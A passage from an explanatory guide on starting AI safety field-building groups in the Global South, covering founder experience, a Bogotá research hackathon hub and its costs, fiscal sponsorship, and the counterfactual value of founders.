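Many beginners' projects also come to nothing. A contractor who spent several weeks cataloguing the field for MATS found a huge number of websites by people who had got excited one weekend, announced a project and never done anything more (*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, 2026).

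The people behind the more successful groups had some experience. In the profile *Leo Hyams*, the founder of AI Safety South Africa describes working as a machine learning research engineer. Hyams also led a team that completed four research tasks for Britain's AI Security Institute. One colleague had directed Effective Altruism South Africa, and another had managed projects in the film industry. The Argentine scholarship relied on university researchers as mentors.

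80,000 Hours says that field-builders don't need any specific experience, and points out that MATS began as a part-time project by Stanford students. But those students lived within an hour of many of the world's leading AI safety researchers, while a student in Accra would have to find mentors online. One field-builder who used to organise effective altruism groups described the move to AI safety as long and difficult, because even junior staff need to know the field's organisations and research well. Running an introductory course takes much less knowledge than deciding what a country's researchers should work on.

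A beginner can start by running an event that someone else designed. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes a weekend research competition that Apart Research held at 17 sites. The Bogotá site cost about $3,430, or $104 per participant, and Apart paid for most of it. Its teams finished 11 reports, four of which won prizes or honourable mentions in the worldwide competition. Apart provided the judging and the prizes, and the organiser used AI agents to build the website and draft invitations. Fourteen of the 16 participants who answered a survey said they were now trying to move into AI safety, though the organiser cautioned against relying much on that figure.

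New groups can also use the legal structure of a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and manages grants for a project, usually for a fee. The ILINA Program, which trains African graduates to research extreme risks from AI, receives money through a sponsor called BERI, according to the comments on Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*. The Cape Town fellowship set aside 8% of its budget for fiscal sponsorship.

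Founders are replaceable too. If someone else would have started the Buenos Aires hub two years later, its founders' counterfactual impact is roughly what the hub achieves in those two years, plus whatever they do better than the later founder would have. That can still be a lot if AI timelines are short.

If nobody comes back for a second event, the organiser has lost a few weekends. If capable people keep coming, the group will soon need someone more senior, and the organiser should look for that person before applying for a large grant. Until then, the organiser can keep a research or government job, which pays a salary and builds the career capital that field-building doesn't.
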